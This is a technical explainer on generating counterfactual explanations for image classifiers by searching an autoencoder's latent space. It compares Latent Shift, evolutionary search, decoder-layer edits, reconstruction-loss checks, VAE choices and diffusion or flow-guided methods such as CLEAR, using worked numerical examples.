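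Many implementations use Adam, an optimizer that divides each number's step by the recent size of its gradient. Goldwasser and Hooker used it with an initial learning rate of 0.01 on faces. Adam copes well with tiny gradients, but it also changes the direction of the search. Its first step moves every latent number by almost the same amount, including those that hardly affect the score. The image change is no longer proportional to JJᵀG, and parts of it may matter little to the classifier. Plain gradient steps are slower but easier to interpret. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, some searches also got stuck at the starting point with Adam, but moved when plain gradient descent with momentum was used at the same learning rate.

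Another option is to smooth the classifier's gradient. *SCE-LITE-HQ* trains a second classifier to imitate the first with smoother gradients, and uses it to guide the search. In Zeid and Bender's test on a hair-colour classifier, 44.4% of the flips found with the original classifier's gradient also changed the smoothed classifier's prediction, compared with 86.7% of those found with the smoothed classifier's gradient. This test favours the smoothed classifier, which is used both to guide the search and to check the result. SmoothGrad, which averages the original classifier's gradient over noisy copies of the image, reached 80.0% and needs no second classifier. If a second classifier guides the search, the original should still score the final image, since the image is meant to explain the original.

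### One direction or repeated updates

Latent Shift computes the gradient only once. Each value of λ then needs just one decoding and one scoring, so making a whole sequence of images takes little compute. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues turned these sequences into short videos of chest X-rays in which a sign of disease grows or fades. Positive values of λ exaggerate the feature and negative values remove it.

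They chose λ so that the prediction fell by 30% at one end of the video and rose by 5% at the other, because the disease was easiest to see as it disappeared. To find the lower end, their program starts at zero and lowers λ by 10 at a time until the prediction stops falling or has fallen far enough, or until λ reaches −1,000. Values of λ too close to zero barely change the image or the prediction, while values too far from zero distort the image so that it no longer represents the disease. The useful range depends on the decoder, so it has to be found again for each new autoencoder.

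However, the direction is correct only at the starting point. In the stroke example, the gradient at the start is (2, 0), so Latent Shift changes the stroke's length but not its curl. The score peaks at −1, a probability of 27%, and then falls, so no value of λ changes the classifier's answer. The repeated search succeeds because the gradient includes the curl once the stroke has some length.

Something similar may have happened when Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) applied Latent Shift to three-dimensional CT scans in *Explaining 3D Computed Tomography Classifiers with Counterfactuals*. Their search stopped when the prediction stopped falling, or when pixel values had changed by more than 5% in total, which they treat as a sign of failure. For 77 scans with fluid around the lungs, the average prediction fell from 0.24 to 0.15, about halfway to the 0.05 average for scans without fluid.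 Searching in a single direction may explain the shortfall, but so may limited memory, which meant that each search could change at most 12 slices of a scan. Larger groups of slices gave larger reductions.

One direction is often enough for a quick look at what a classifier responds to, or for comparing several classifiers with the same autoencoder. Repeated updates are better when the image has to reach a particular score.

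### Where to stop

The usual target is a probability of 0.5. This gives the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision, and it makes different images comparable. (With more than two classes, the target class can rank first at a lower probability, but anything above 0.5 guarantees it.) However, the final image then lies on the decision boundary, so rounding its pixel values to save it could flip the decision back.

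Goldwasser and Hooker used a target of 0.5 for digits. For face photographs, they used targets further from the boundary: 0.75 for faces that started below 0.5 and 0.25 for the others. Even so, three of the six examples they show for a smile classifier changed only subtly. A target further from the boundary makes the change easier to see, but it also adds changes that weren't needed to alter the decision. At 0.99, the image may be closer to what the classifier has learned as a typical smile than to an explanation of its decision about this face. One way to avoid having to choose a single target is to run the search to a high one, save the images along the path, and mark the first image where the decision changed.

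Their best-known example is a 6 that the classifier labeled as a 0. They had trained the classifier for only one pass through the data, to an accuracy of 97%, so that there would be enough mistakes to study. Each step of the latent search raised the probability of "6" and lengthened the stroke that sticks out at the top left. This suggests that the classifier got the digit wrong because the stroke was too short. Searches on other misclassified digits gave similar results. For instance, an 8 that the classifier had labeled as a 1 had a base that didn't join up.

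In these examples the search moves towards the true class, so the final image is not adversarial. Lengthening the stroke is enough to correct the mistake, but the short stroke may not have been the only cause. The clean lines come partly from the autoencoder, which Goldwasser and Hooker trained with extra penalties that favour sparse ink and smooth edges. It could not easily have produced a correction made of scattered grey pixels, even if the classifier would have responded to one.

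The search also needs a step limit, to save time and to exclude results that no longer resemble the original. A search can reach the limit even when its settings are sound. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) varied the strength of a classifier's regularization, a constraint on its weights during training, which changed the average distance between the data and the decision boundary. Searches succeeded less often when this distance was larger, although the classifiers' accuracy hardly changed. Two equally accurate classifiers can therefore have quite different flip rates under the same step limit. A paper that reports a flip rate should also report the limit and how it handled failed searches, since leaving them out makes the method look better than it is.

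### The 2020 comparison on MNIST

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Latent-CF with several pixel searches on images of 4s and 9s, always with a target of 0.5. The images and networks were small, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what each kind of search does well.

| Search | Pixels changed | Time per image | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel descent | 96.9% | 0.32 s | 0.1048 |
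| Pixel descent with brightness limits | 60.0% | 0.39 s | 0.1121 |
| Pixel descent with Wachter's distance | 46.5% | 0.41 s | 0.1314 |
| Prototype method | 15.5% | 7.3 s | 0.1294 |
| Latent-CF, plain autoencoder | 29.7% | 1.38 s | 0.1326 |
| Latent-CF, VAE | 29.4% | 1.30 s | 0.1332 |

The prototype method, by Van Looveren and Klaise, searches over pixels but uses an autoencoder in its objective. The objective is the sum of five terms: one for the class, two that keep the pixel change small and sparse, one that penalizes images the autoencoder reconstructs badly, and one that pulls the image's code towards a prototype. The prototype is the average code of the nearest training examples of the target class.

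This method tended to overshoot the 0.5 target. It changed the fewest pixels, about half as many as Latent-CF, but some of those changes were stray marks near the border. The percentage of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether a change makes sense, because a longer stroke may need 50 pixels and a meaningless dot only one. Latent-CF could compute its gradients directly and the prototype method could not, so the difference in speed is only partly due to the objectives.

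The density score is meant to measure realism. For each pixel, Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated how common each brightness is at that position among images of the target class. They then looked up the estimate for each pixel's brightness in the counterfactual and averaged the results. They acknowledge that this doesn't estimate the probability of the whole image.

The score does not account for how pixels go together. In a class of two-pixel images where exactly one pixel is lit, each equally often, an image with both pixels lit never occurs, but it gets the same score as a real one because each pixel is lit half the time. Similarly, a fake 9 made by copying each pixel from a different real 9 would look like a ragged blur, but on average it would score about as well as a real 9. The table shows the same weakness, since Latent-CF beat the pixel search with Wachter's distance by less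 than 1% on this score, although that search altered far more pixels. The score does detect ink in the corners, which probably explains most of plain pixel descent's low result.

### Searching without gradients

All these searches need the gradient of f, which is unavailable when the classifier is a black box that returns only scores, such as a commercial service. One can estimate the gradient by changing each latent number slightly in turn and scoring the result, but with 64 latent numbers this takes 64 extra calls to the classifier at every step.

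*A Generic and Model-Agnostic Exemplar Synthetization Framework for Explainable AI* (Barbalau, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) uses an evolutionary search instead. The search starts with 50 random codes, decodes and scores them, and keeps the ten best. It then makes two copies of each, alters each copy by a mix of a random change and the change that produced its parent, and again keeps the ten best of the whole group. This repeats until all ten are close enough to the target.

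They compared this with gradient descent on a facial-expression classifier, with a target confidence above 95%. The evolutionary search succeeded in all 1,000 runs, averaging 263 classifier calls and 0.12 seconds. Gradient descent succeeded in 955 runs, averaging 378 calls and 3.77 seconds. This doesn't show that gradients are unhelpful in general, because the evolutionary search had 50 starting points rather than one and could score many codes at once. The objective was also a squared error on probabilities, which can produce the tiny gradients described above. In early trials, Barbalau and colleagues saw the gradient fall from around 10⁻¹ to around 10⁻⁸ in fewer than five steps.

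Their search also starts from random codes, so it produces typical examples of a class rather than a changed version of a given image. Explaining a particular image would require starting the population near E(x) and penalizing codes that move far from it. Without the penalty, the random changes could alter many features that don't affect the classifier's output.

A simpler option is to find a similar training example that the classifier puts in the other class, and move the code in a straight line towards that example's code. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) does this for the behaviour of trained agents and stops as soon as the outcome changes. The method needs few calls and will usually succeed, because the line ends at an example that already has the desired outcome. But moving along the line changes everything that differs between the two examples.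 If the nearest smiling face has darker hair, the hair gets darker too, whether or not the classifier responds to it.

*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the search with a single calculation. It trains a linear classifier on the codes to imitate f, with weights w and a score of wᵀz. To change the image along a chosen latent direction v, it adds

−2(wᵀz / wᵀv)·v

to the code, which exactly reverses the sign of the linear score. A score of −2 becomes +2, so a probability of 12% becomes 88%, well past the boundary. If v hardly affects the linear score, then wᵀv is close to zero and the step becomes enormous. The result is also only as good as the imitation, so f itself should score the decoded image.

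### Changing a layer in the middle of the decoder

The code is not the only place to make changes. A decoder is a stack of layers, and the early ones tend to determine the general content of the image while the later ones fill in detail. Čermák and Adam (2021), in *Adversarial examples by perturbing high-level features in intermediate decoder layers*, split the decoder into two parts, D₁ and D₂, and add a change p between them:

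x′ = D₂(D₁(z) + p)

The search adjusts p while the code z stays fixed. This is an ordinary latent search if D₁ is the identity and D₂ is the whole decoder, and a pixel search if D₁ is the whole decoder and D₂ is the identity. Splitting the decoder anywhere in between gives a compromise between the two.

Their search also runs in the opposite direction from the others. It starts from an image that the classifier already puts in the target class and moves it towards the original without changing the classifier's answer. If a step would take the image out of the target class, the program repeatedly halves the interval between the old and new positions until it finds a point that stays in the class. Every image on the path is therefore a successful flip, even if the search ends early.

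In their tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they changed pictures of animals until a classifier called them broccoli. Changing the first intermediate layer of the decoder turned a bird entirely black and made its background uniform. Changing the third produced something close to pixel noise. They chose the second, where the changes included a longer beak, a different fur texture and lighter grass. The starting picture left traces, especially in the early layers. For example, the results from one broccoli picture tended toward white.

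An intermediate layer is useful when a feature, such as the shape of a beak, is too small or too local for the code to control separately. But it also weakens the decoder's protection against unrealistic images. A typical layer might have 32 channels on a 7-by-7 grid, which is 1,568 numbers, twice as many as an MNIST image has pixels. The search is no longer limited to 64 directions, and D₁(z) + p may be something that D₁ can't produce from any code. D₂ can then produce images that the full decoder can't.

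Čermák and Adam were trying to fool classifiers, for example into labelling a bird as broccoli when the only visible change was a longer beak. Their results show that changes to a middle layer can be visible and easy to name, but not that they make good explanations. The search must also still start from a picture that the decoder can reproduce, because it measures changes from the reconstruction.

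## Choosing an autoencoder and measuring what it loses

Reconstructing an image changes it before the search begins, and can also change the classifier's score. The reconstruction error depends on the autoencoder's bottleneck, training data and loss, but the autoencoder with the smallest error doesn't always give the best explanations.

### Splitting the score change in two

Every latent search involves three images: the original x, its reconstruction g(E(x)), and the final image g(z′), where z′ is the code at which the search stops. Scoring all three splits the total change into two parts:

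f(x) − f(g(z′)) = [f(x) − f(g(E(x)))] + [f(g(E(x))) − f(g(z′))]

Reconstruction causes the change in the first bracket, and the search causes the change in the second. Suppose a classifier gives a chest X-ray a 0.92 probability of showing an enlarged heart, gives the reconstruction 0.71 and gives the final image 0.45 (invented figures). Reconstruction accounts for 0.21 of the 0.47 drop, and the search accounts for the other 0.26. It would be wrong to write in a caption that a smaller heart lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.45, because nearly half of the drop happened before the search changed anything.

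The shares depend on whether we measure the drop in probabilities or raw scores. The raw scores for these probabilities are 2.44, 0.90 and −0.20, so reconstruction causes 59% of the drop in raw score, compared with 45% of the drop in probability. Raw scores are better for comparing images with different starting points, since a probability close to 0 or 1 barely changes even when the raw score changes a lot. The two parts can have opposite signs. If reconstruction raised the probability from 0.92 to 0.97 and the search then lowered it to 0.45, the search's part would be larger than the total drop.

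Sometimes reconstructing an image is enough to change the classifier's answer. Goldwasser and Hooker's algorithm checks the score before it takes a step, so it would then return the unmodified reconstruction as the counterfactual. A flip rate that compares final images with originals counts this as a success, even though the search changed nothing. It is better to count these images separately.

Cohen and colleagues measured how much reconstruction alone changed predictions for the autoencoder they used with Latent Shift. They ran three chest X-ray classifiers on original images and their reconstructions, with 500 images for each combination of classifier, disease and label. On average, reconstruction lowered the prediction by 0.12 for images labelled as showing the disease and by 0.04 for the others. The drop also depended on the classifier. For images labelled as showing an enlarged heart,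 one classifier's average prediction fell from 0.60 to 0.57, while another's fell from 0.70 to 0.50. An autoencoder that works well with one classifier may therefore work badly with another, even for the same disease.

Published results don't always separate the effect of reconstruction from the effect of the search. In the later CT study by Cohen and colleagues, the average prediction was 0.24 for the original scans and 0.15 for the counterfactuals. The search changes at most 12 slices of a scan, but the decoder redraws every slice, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) avoids this problem by measuring every score change relative to the reconstruction.

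### How a small pixel error can hide a large loss

Squared error can be lower for an autoencoder that erases the feature a classifier is meant to detect than for one that keeps it. Suppose an X-ray of 256 by 256 pixels contains a small nodule, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels that are 0.5 brighter than their surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1. An autoencoder that erases the nodule and copies everything else perfectly has a squared error of 25 × 0.5², or 6.25. Another keeps the nodule but gets every pixel wrong by 0.02, which is about five grey levels and hard to see. Its squared error is 65,536 × 0.02², or 26.2, about four times as high.

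Training makes this worse because the loss is an average over many images. If one image in a hundred has a nodule, erasing every nodule adds only 0.06 to the average loss per image. A short code will encode lung size or the patient's posture first, because these affect thousands of pixels in every image.

In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed that the autoencoders in modern image generators have this weakness too. They collected images containing 76,126 legible words and 17,700 faces, reconstructed the images with the autoencoders, and ran a text recognizer and a face-recognition model on the results. They kept only words that the recognizer had read correctly in the original, so any mistake on the reconstruction was due to the autoencoder. The autoencoders had trouble preserving text and faces, especially small ones.

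Wu and colleagues also give examples in which the usual measures of image quality rank reconstructions differently than people do. The measures were PSNR, a logarithmic form of the average squared error; SSIM, which compares local brightness, contrast and structure; and LPIPS, which compares features computed by a pretrained network. All three score the whole image, so errors in a small word or face have little effect on them.

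### Checks to run before any search

Since image-quality measures can miss these losses, it makes sense to test the reconstructions with the classifier itself. The following checks need no search, only images that the autoencoder didn't see in training:

- Compute the share of images for which f chooses the same class on the original and the reconstruction.
- For each class, average the score shift f(g(E(x))) − f(x), and also average its size without the sign.
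- Put originals and reconstructions side by side, along with the difference between them, and look at any small feature that could decide the class.

In *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography*, Bertrand and Cardei (2026) made similar measurements on 520 images of breast lesions. They compared two autoencoders with a diffusion model that adds noise to an image and then removes it. One classifier distinguished calcifications from masses, and two others distinguished benign from malignant lesions. All three classifiers stayed frozen, so any change in their outputs came from the reconstruction.

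| Reconstruction by | SSIM | Agreement on lesion type | Agreement on benign or malignant | Change in AUC, benign or malignant | Average size of probability shift, benign or malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GAN | 0.989 | 97.5% | 88.8% | +0.004 | 0.076 |
| VQ-VAE-GAN | 0.980 | 96.5% | 86.5% | −0.001 | 0.082 |
| Diffusion | 0.408 | 69.2% | 60.4% | −0.253 | 0.218 |

The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant lesion scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. It hardly changed with either autoencoder, so Bertrand and Cardei conclude that both preserve the diagnosis. They consider agreement the least informative measure because the predictions that flipped were for borderline cases.

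That conclusion is reasonable for judging a screening system but not for explaining single images. If one malignant lesion goes from 0.55 to 0.45 and another from 0.45 to 0.55, the AUC and accuracy stay the same, but both classifications have flipped. A counterfactual explains the decision about one image, so a flip rate of 11% to 14% from reconstruction alone is a serious problem. Borderline images also need the least change from the search, so reconstruction can easily account for most of their total change.

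Two features of the experiment probably make the autoencoders look better than they would in a latent search. Bertrand and Cardei gave the decoder the lesion's class label, so it could produce malignant-looking detail that the code didn't contain. They also used a skip connection, which passes detail from the encoder to the decoder around the bottleneck. A search that changes only the code can't change that detail.

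Reconstruction preserved lesion type better than the distinction between benign and malignant, which suggests that it loses fine features more easily than coarse ones. But the lesion-type classifier was also much more accurate (92%, against 73% for masses and 56% for calcifications), and a weaker classifier usually has more images near its decision boundary, where a small shift is enough to change the prediction.

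The score shift needs to be averaged separately for each class because shifts in opposite directions can cancel. An autoencoder that makes every image more typical might lower the scores of diseased images by 0.1 and raise those of healthy ones by 0.1, making the overall average zero. Cohen and colleagues suspected that their chest X-ray autoencoder removed features that cause high predictions, and the larger drop for diseased images fits this. But diseased images started with higher predictions, so their scores could drop more.

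A classifier can give the same answer for an original and its reconstruction but base it on different evidence. Bertrand and Cardei computed maps of the regions that influenced each classifier and compared the maps for originals with those for reconstructions. With the two autoencoders, the similarity was between 0.78 and 0.84 for one kind of map and between 0.87 and 0.90 for another, where 1 is a perfect match. Map similarity also differed more clearly between the two autoencoders than the AUC did.

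Resizing an image can itself shift f's score. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari's face autoencoder worked at 256 by 256 pixels and their classifiers at 224 by 224. When the sizes differ like this, the original should go through the same resizing before f scores it, so that a change caused by resizing isn't attributed to the reconstruction.

### The bottleneck experiment on chest X-rays

The bottleneck is the most direct way to control how much an autoencoder loses. In their 2021 work on Latent Shift, Cohen and colleagues trained autoencoders with bottlenecks of different sizes and used each to explain the same classifier's prediction of an enlarged heart. With a large bottleneck, the search made spotty changes in the region of the heart that didn't clearly make it larger or smaller. With a smaller one, the size of the heart changed. If the bottleneck was too small, the reconstruction lost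 fine structures such as the ribs. They chose 4,608 latent numbers, or about one for every 11 pixels of the classifier's 224-by-224 input. (Goldwasser and Hooker's digit autoencoder has a similar ratio.)

They also measured how well the changed regions matched boxes experts had drawn around the heart. For each image, they selected as many of the most-changed pixels as the box contained, then divided the area shared by those pixels and the box by the total area they covered. Unexpectedly, larger bottlenecks scored higher on this measure, although their explanations looked worse. The score also fell late in training, while the reconstruction error was still decreasing.

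The evidence linking bottleneck size to overlap is weak. The main text reports the link as a finding, but the caption of the appendix plot, which covers only ten images, reports no strong trend. The researchers themselves judged that the explanations looked worse, and they did so for one disease and one classifier.

If the link is real, it may be because enlarging a heart mostly changes pixels along its edge, while the experts' box also covers the middle. Spots scattered over the whole heart can therefore overlap the box better than a clean change in size. One of the two radiologists in the study noticed that the explanations often highlighted the boundary of an abnormality rather than the abnormality itself. Overlap with a box measures roughly where the image changed, but not whether the change makes sense.

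### Why better reconstruction can give worse explanations

A larger bottleneck lets the decoder reproduce more detail, which the search can then change. Each extra latent dimension adds a column to the decoder's Jacobian J, so JJᵀ removes less of the pixel gradient.

Small details can quickly dominate the result. In an invented example, the pixel gradient has a component of 1 along the direction that enlarges the heart and 0.2 along each direction in which the decoder can draw a small patch. All these directions have the same stretch factor. A gradient step changes the image along each direction in proportion to its component, so the gain in score is proportional to the component squared, which is 1 for the heart and 0.04 for each patch.

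| Patches the decoder can draw | Share of the score gain that comes from heart size |
|---|---|
| 10 | 71% |
| 100 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

With 1,000 patches, the search reaches its target before the heart visibly changes, even though the classifier is five times as sensitive to heart size as to any one patch. The effect is weaker if the decoder stretches the patches less than it stretches heart size.

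Reconstruction error also doesn't measure what happens when the code changes, so two autoencoders with identical reconstruction errors can give quite different explanations. If we multiply one latent number by ten at the end of the encoder and divide it by ten at the start of the decoder, every reconstruction stays the same. But that number's column in J becomes a tenth as large, and a gradient step changes the image along it by a hundredth as much.

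Cohen and colleagues have a related explanation for why the overlap falls late in training. They suggest that learning to copy small details makes it harder to control an image's major features. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. In *CF-OPT*, Vivier-Ardisson, Forel and colleagues (2024) found that the code's size had no significant effect on their counterfactuals, apart from its known effect on the quality of the VAE's images. Their images were computer-game maps made from a few kinds of terrain, which may leave less room for spotty changes than an X-ray does.

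A sensible approach is to start with a small bottleneck and enlarge it only until the reconstructions pass the checks above. A few searches can then show whether the changes are spotty, which the checks can't detect. If no size both passes the checks and gives clear changes, the training data or the loss may be the problem.

### Training data and loss

An autoencoder learns to reconstruct features that are common in its training images. If it were trained only on healthy hearts, it would probably reconstruct an enlarged heart as a more normal one, leaving little of the enlargement for the search to remove. The training images should therefore include every class that the search starts from or aims for. Balasubramanian and colleagues used the classifier's training set, but such a set can be too small for a large autoencoder, and using it doesn't guarantee accurate reconstructions. Goldwasser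 and Hooker trained a face generator on the same collection of photographs as their classifiers, but some of its reconstructions still altered a person's profile, eyes or hair.

Using an existing autoencoder trained on a broad collection of images is easier than training a new one but may not work as well. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari used one trained on general photographs to explain a classifier of water birds and land birds. They had difficulty changing the birds' features with it, which they attributed to the breadth of its training data. For CT scans, Cohen and colleagues trained their own autoencoder on 1,447,551 slices from 12,686 scans, which took 810 hours on one graphics processor. Using slices gave them far more training examples than whole scans would have. They halved the images' resolution, which removes some fine detail before encoding.

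A domain-specific autoencoder sometimes works on kinds of images that were not in its training data. The medical-image autoencoder in *MedVAE* (2025) had the highest PSNR on wrist X-rays among the methods compared, although its training data contained no X-rays of bones and muscles. PSNR can miss small losses, but the evaluation also included ratings of how well the reconstructions preserved diagnostic features and whether they contained artifacts.

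The reconstruction loss determines what the decoder outputs when the code doesn't specify a detail. Suppose that among images with nearly the same code, one in ten has a bright spot in the same place. A decoder trained to minimize squared error outputs the average, which is a spot at a tenth of its real brightness, while one trained to minimize absolute error outputs the median, which is no spot at all. Cohen and colleagues added the two losses for their chest X-rays, hoping to capture both large and small features.

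Both losses tend to blur fine texture, so the CT autoencoder also used a perceptual loss, which compares features from a pretrained network, and an adversarial loss like that of a VAE-GAN. These give sharper pictures, but an adversarial loss doesn't penalize realistic detail that wasn't in the original, so sharp reconstructions need the same checks as blurred ones.

The loss can also include the model that the search is meant to explain. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues studied a network that estimates how costly it is to cross each part of a map, followed by a program that finds the cheapest route. A VAE trained in the usual way could change the estimated costs, and therefore the route, before any search began. They added a penalty to its training loss:

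α · ‖φ(x) − φ(g(z))‖²

Here φ is the cost-estimating network and α sets the weight of the penalty. For a classifier, the raw scores could replace φ. On 1,000 test maps, a larger α brought the original route closer to the best route on the reconstructed map, and values of α up to 2 also reduced the ordinary pixel error. In 50 searches per setting, VAEs with α of at least 0.5 gave significantly better counterfactuals, judged by their distance from the original map and how typical their codes were. That measurement used the VAE trained with α = 2, which may have favoured similar VAEs.

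This penalty directly reduces the reconstruction part of the score change, but it has two drawbacks. Each classifier needs its own autoencoder, so one can no longer use the same decoder to compare several classifiers. The penalty also requires only that the outputs match, so a decoder could satisfy it by adding a faint pattern that raises the score, without restoring the feature that the original score depended on. Visual inspection is therefore still necessary, even when the scores agree almost perfectly.

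### Plain autoencoder or VAE

A VAE leaves fewer gaps between its codes, but this made little difference in Balasubramanian and colleagues' searches on digits. On loan applications with six variables, the plain autoencoder scored slightly higher than the VAE on their density measure (0.0431 versus 0.0405). Both tasks were simple, and both searches stopped at the decision boundary. A search that goes further from its starting code is more likely to reach a gap, so these results may not hold for larger changes.

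A VAE may also fail to encode small features, such as a tiny nodule, because they may not improve the reconstruction enough. Its Kullback–Leibler term penalizes information in the code, so encoding a feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction loss by more than it increases this penalty.

One clear advantage of a VAE is that the distribution of its codes is approximately known, so unusual codes can be detected. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues used codes of 64 numbers. When such codes are drawn from a standard normal distribution, nearly all have a length close to √64, or 8. The all-zero code has the highest probability density, but it is not typical because its length is 0. The researchers therefore penalized the squared difference between a code's length and its expected length. This made the counterfactuals more plausible by their measures and hardly affected the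 total loss. By contrast, a penalty that pulled codes towards zero made the loss rise steeply as the penalty's weight increased.

Another type of autoencoder, the VQ-VAE, replaces each part of the code with the nearest entry in a learned list. Bertrand and Cardei's version, with 512 entries, reconstructed slightly worse than the otherwise identical model with continuous codes. The replacement can also hinder a search that changes the code before this step, because changes too small to select a different entry have no effect. The CT study used a VQ-VAE successfully, so this problem doesn't rule out using one.

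A plain autoencoder is often enough for a first attempt. A VAE is worth the extra work if the search has to move far through the latent space or needs a penalty on unusual codes.

### Adding the decoded difference back to the original

Even a good autoencoder loses something. One way to restore it is to decode the codes from before and after the search and add only the difference to the original image:

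x′ = x + g(z′) − g(E(x))

If the search changes nothing, this formula returns the original exactly. It is the same as adding the residual, x − g(E(x)), to the final decoded image. The residual contains everything the autoencoder lost, such as the ribs in an X-ray or the texture of someone's hair. Cohen and colleagues already draw their maps of changed pixels using differences from the reconstruction, which keeps the reconstruction error out of the maps.

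However, the residual fits the original image and may not fit the changed one. Suppose a pixel in a pen stroke has brightness 1.0, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.8, and the search erases the stroke, lowering the pixel to 0. The formula gives 1.0 + 0 − 0.8 = 0.2, which leaves a grey trace of the stroke. If the autoencoder reconstructs a black pixel as 0.1 and the search lowers it to 0, the formula gives −0.1, which the program has to clip.

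Adding the lost detail back also changes the score. In the X-ray example, the search lowered the raw score by 1.1. If the classifier were linear, adding the same difference to the original would lower its raw score from 2.44 to about 1.3, a probability of 0.79. The decoded image had a probability of 0.45, so restoring the detail would undo the flip. Real classifiers are not linear, so the true score could be higher or lower, and f has to score x′ itself, after any clipping and rounding. A large gap between f(x′) and f(g(z′)) suggests that the classifier responds to something the autoencoder discarded.

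Using the formula during the search as well is safer. At each step, the program adds the residual to g(z) before scoring the image. The search then starts from the original's score of 0.92 instead of the reconstruction's 0.71, so none of the score change comes from reconstruction. The residual never changes, so the program computes it only once. But to reach 0.45, the search has to lower the raw score by 2.64 instead of 1.1, so it will usually need a larger visible change. If the classifier relies mainly on detail in the residual, the search may fail, since it can't change that detail. The result also may not be an image that the decoder can produce.

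No published study seems to test this formula directly, for example by comparing flip rates or readers' judgements with and without the residual. The same arithmetic is common in image compression. *Neural Residual Modeling for Scientific Data Compression under Guaranteed Error Bounds* (2026) describes a method in which a VAE produces an approximate image and a second stage compresses and stores the residual. Compression adds the residual back to the same approximate image it was computed from, so good results there don't show that adding it to an edited image works.

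The closest evidence comes from Bender and colleagues, whose 2026 method edits an image's code and decodes it with a diffusion model. For each image, they store the noise that the decoder needs to reproduce the original exactly, and reuse it after the edit. This noise preserves details that the code doesn't determine, such as pose and texture, so its role is similar to the residual's. When they rank features by how strongly each one affects the classifier, they run the classifier on the decoded image and then encode that image again. They count an edit only if the classifier's answer changed and the intended feature moved in the requested direction.

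Other methods restrict the edit to part of the image (*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, 2023; *CLEAR*, 2026) or fine-tune the decoder to preserve the background (*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, 2025).

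## Adding a diffusion or flow model to the autoencoder

A small autoencoder that works well on digits usually fails the previous section's checks on detailed photographs. A 256-by-256-pixel colour photograph has 250 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, and a short code cannot store details such as teeth, eyelashes or strands of hair. Sevellec and colleagues compared several counterfactual methods on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. They tested one method, which relies on a compact VAE, only on MNIST because reconstruction artifacts would have dominated its results on CIFAR-10.

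A larger autoencoder fixes the reconstructions but also lets the search spread its changes over many small patches. The VAE in the image generator Stable Diffusion turns a 256-by-256 photograph into a 32-by-32 grid with four numbers at each position, or 4,096 numbers. Each position mostly controls one small patch. In *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023) tried a gradient search on the codes of a large autoencoder and got only imperceptible, adversarial changes. When they added a diffusion model that works on the codes, the changes became more meaningful.

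Many current methods therefore use a large pretrained VAE to reproduce the detail and a second model, trained on the codes of real images, to steer the search towards similar codes.

### Diffusion and flow matching

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program mixes random noise ε into a clean code z,

z_t = √α · z + √(1 − α) · ε

and a network learns to predict ε from the mixture. When α is close to 1 the mixture is almost clean, and when α is close to 0 it is almost all noise. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. The VAE's decoder then turns the resulting code into a picture.

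Flow matching uses a simpler mixture:

z_t = t · z + (1 − t) · ε

As t goes from 0 to 1, the mixture moves in a straight line from the noise to the clean code, with velocity z − ε. The network learns to predict this velocity from z_t and t. For example, if a latent number is 2 in the clean code and −1 in the noise, it is 0.8 at t = 0.6 and its velocity is 3. Moving at that velocity for the remaining 0.4 gives 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, the clean value. Many clean codes could have produced the same mixture, so the network learns an average velocity, and the program has to recompute it after every small step.

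Both kinds of model can edit an existing image. The program adds only some noise to the image's code, which removes detail but keeps the general layout. The model then removes the noise while the classifier's gradient pushes the code towards the target class. However, an ordinary classifier gives unreliable gradients on noisy images. DiME, an early diffusion method, avoids this problem by fully denoising the image at every step, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Later methods estimate the clean image in one calculation, as in the example above.

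The classifier's gradient can still point in a different direction from the one the generator would take. LDCE, the method of Farid and colleagues, handles this by filtering the gradient. It runs the diffusion model with and without a description of the target class, and takes the difference as the direction in which the diffusion model would move. Wherever the classifier's gradient points too far from that direction, LDCE sets it to zero. On ImageNet the filter improved realism (FID, explained below, fell from 21.7 to 14.0) but lowered the flip rate from 98.4% to 83.1%.

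This filter is risky when the goal is to explain a classifier. If the classifier recognizes a class partly by a watermark that the diffusion model doesn't associate with that class, the filter is likely to discard the part of the gradient that would have revealed the classifier's reliance on the watermark.

### How CLEAR makes a counterfactual

*CLEAR* uses flow matching and usually weakens conflicting gradients instead of deleting them. The VAE, the flow model and the classifier all stay frozen. To add a smile to a face, the program does the following:

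1. Encode the photograph and mix 60% of the code with 40% noise, which corresponds to t = 0.6.
2. Compute the flow's velocity v at the current code.
3. Extrapolate along v to t = 1 and decode, which gives a rough estimate of the finished picture.
4. Replace everything outside the current mask with the original photograph, and score the result with the classifier.
5. Backpropagate from the classification loss to the code. The direction u that lowers the loss is the classifier's push towards "smiling".
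6. If u partly opposes v, weaken the opposing part.
7. Multiply the remaining push by up to 8, without letting it become longer than v, and add it to v.
8. Compute a new mask. Inside it, move the code in the combined direction; outside it, follow v alone.
9. Increase t by 0.02 and go back to step 2, until t reaches 1 after 20 steps.
10. Decode the final code and restore the original pixels outside the final mask.

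Step 6 splits u into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. If the cosine of the angle between u and v is negative, the program multiplies the part along v by 1 − β, where

β = −cos(u, v) / 0.5

with a maximum of 1. Suppose v is (1, 0) and u is (−0.2, 0.98). The cosine is −0.2, so β is 0.4 and the push becomes (−0.12, 0.98). At angles of 120 degrees or more, the program removes the opposing part completely.

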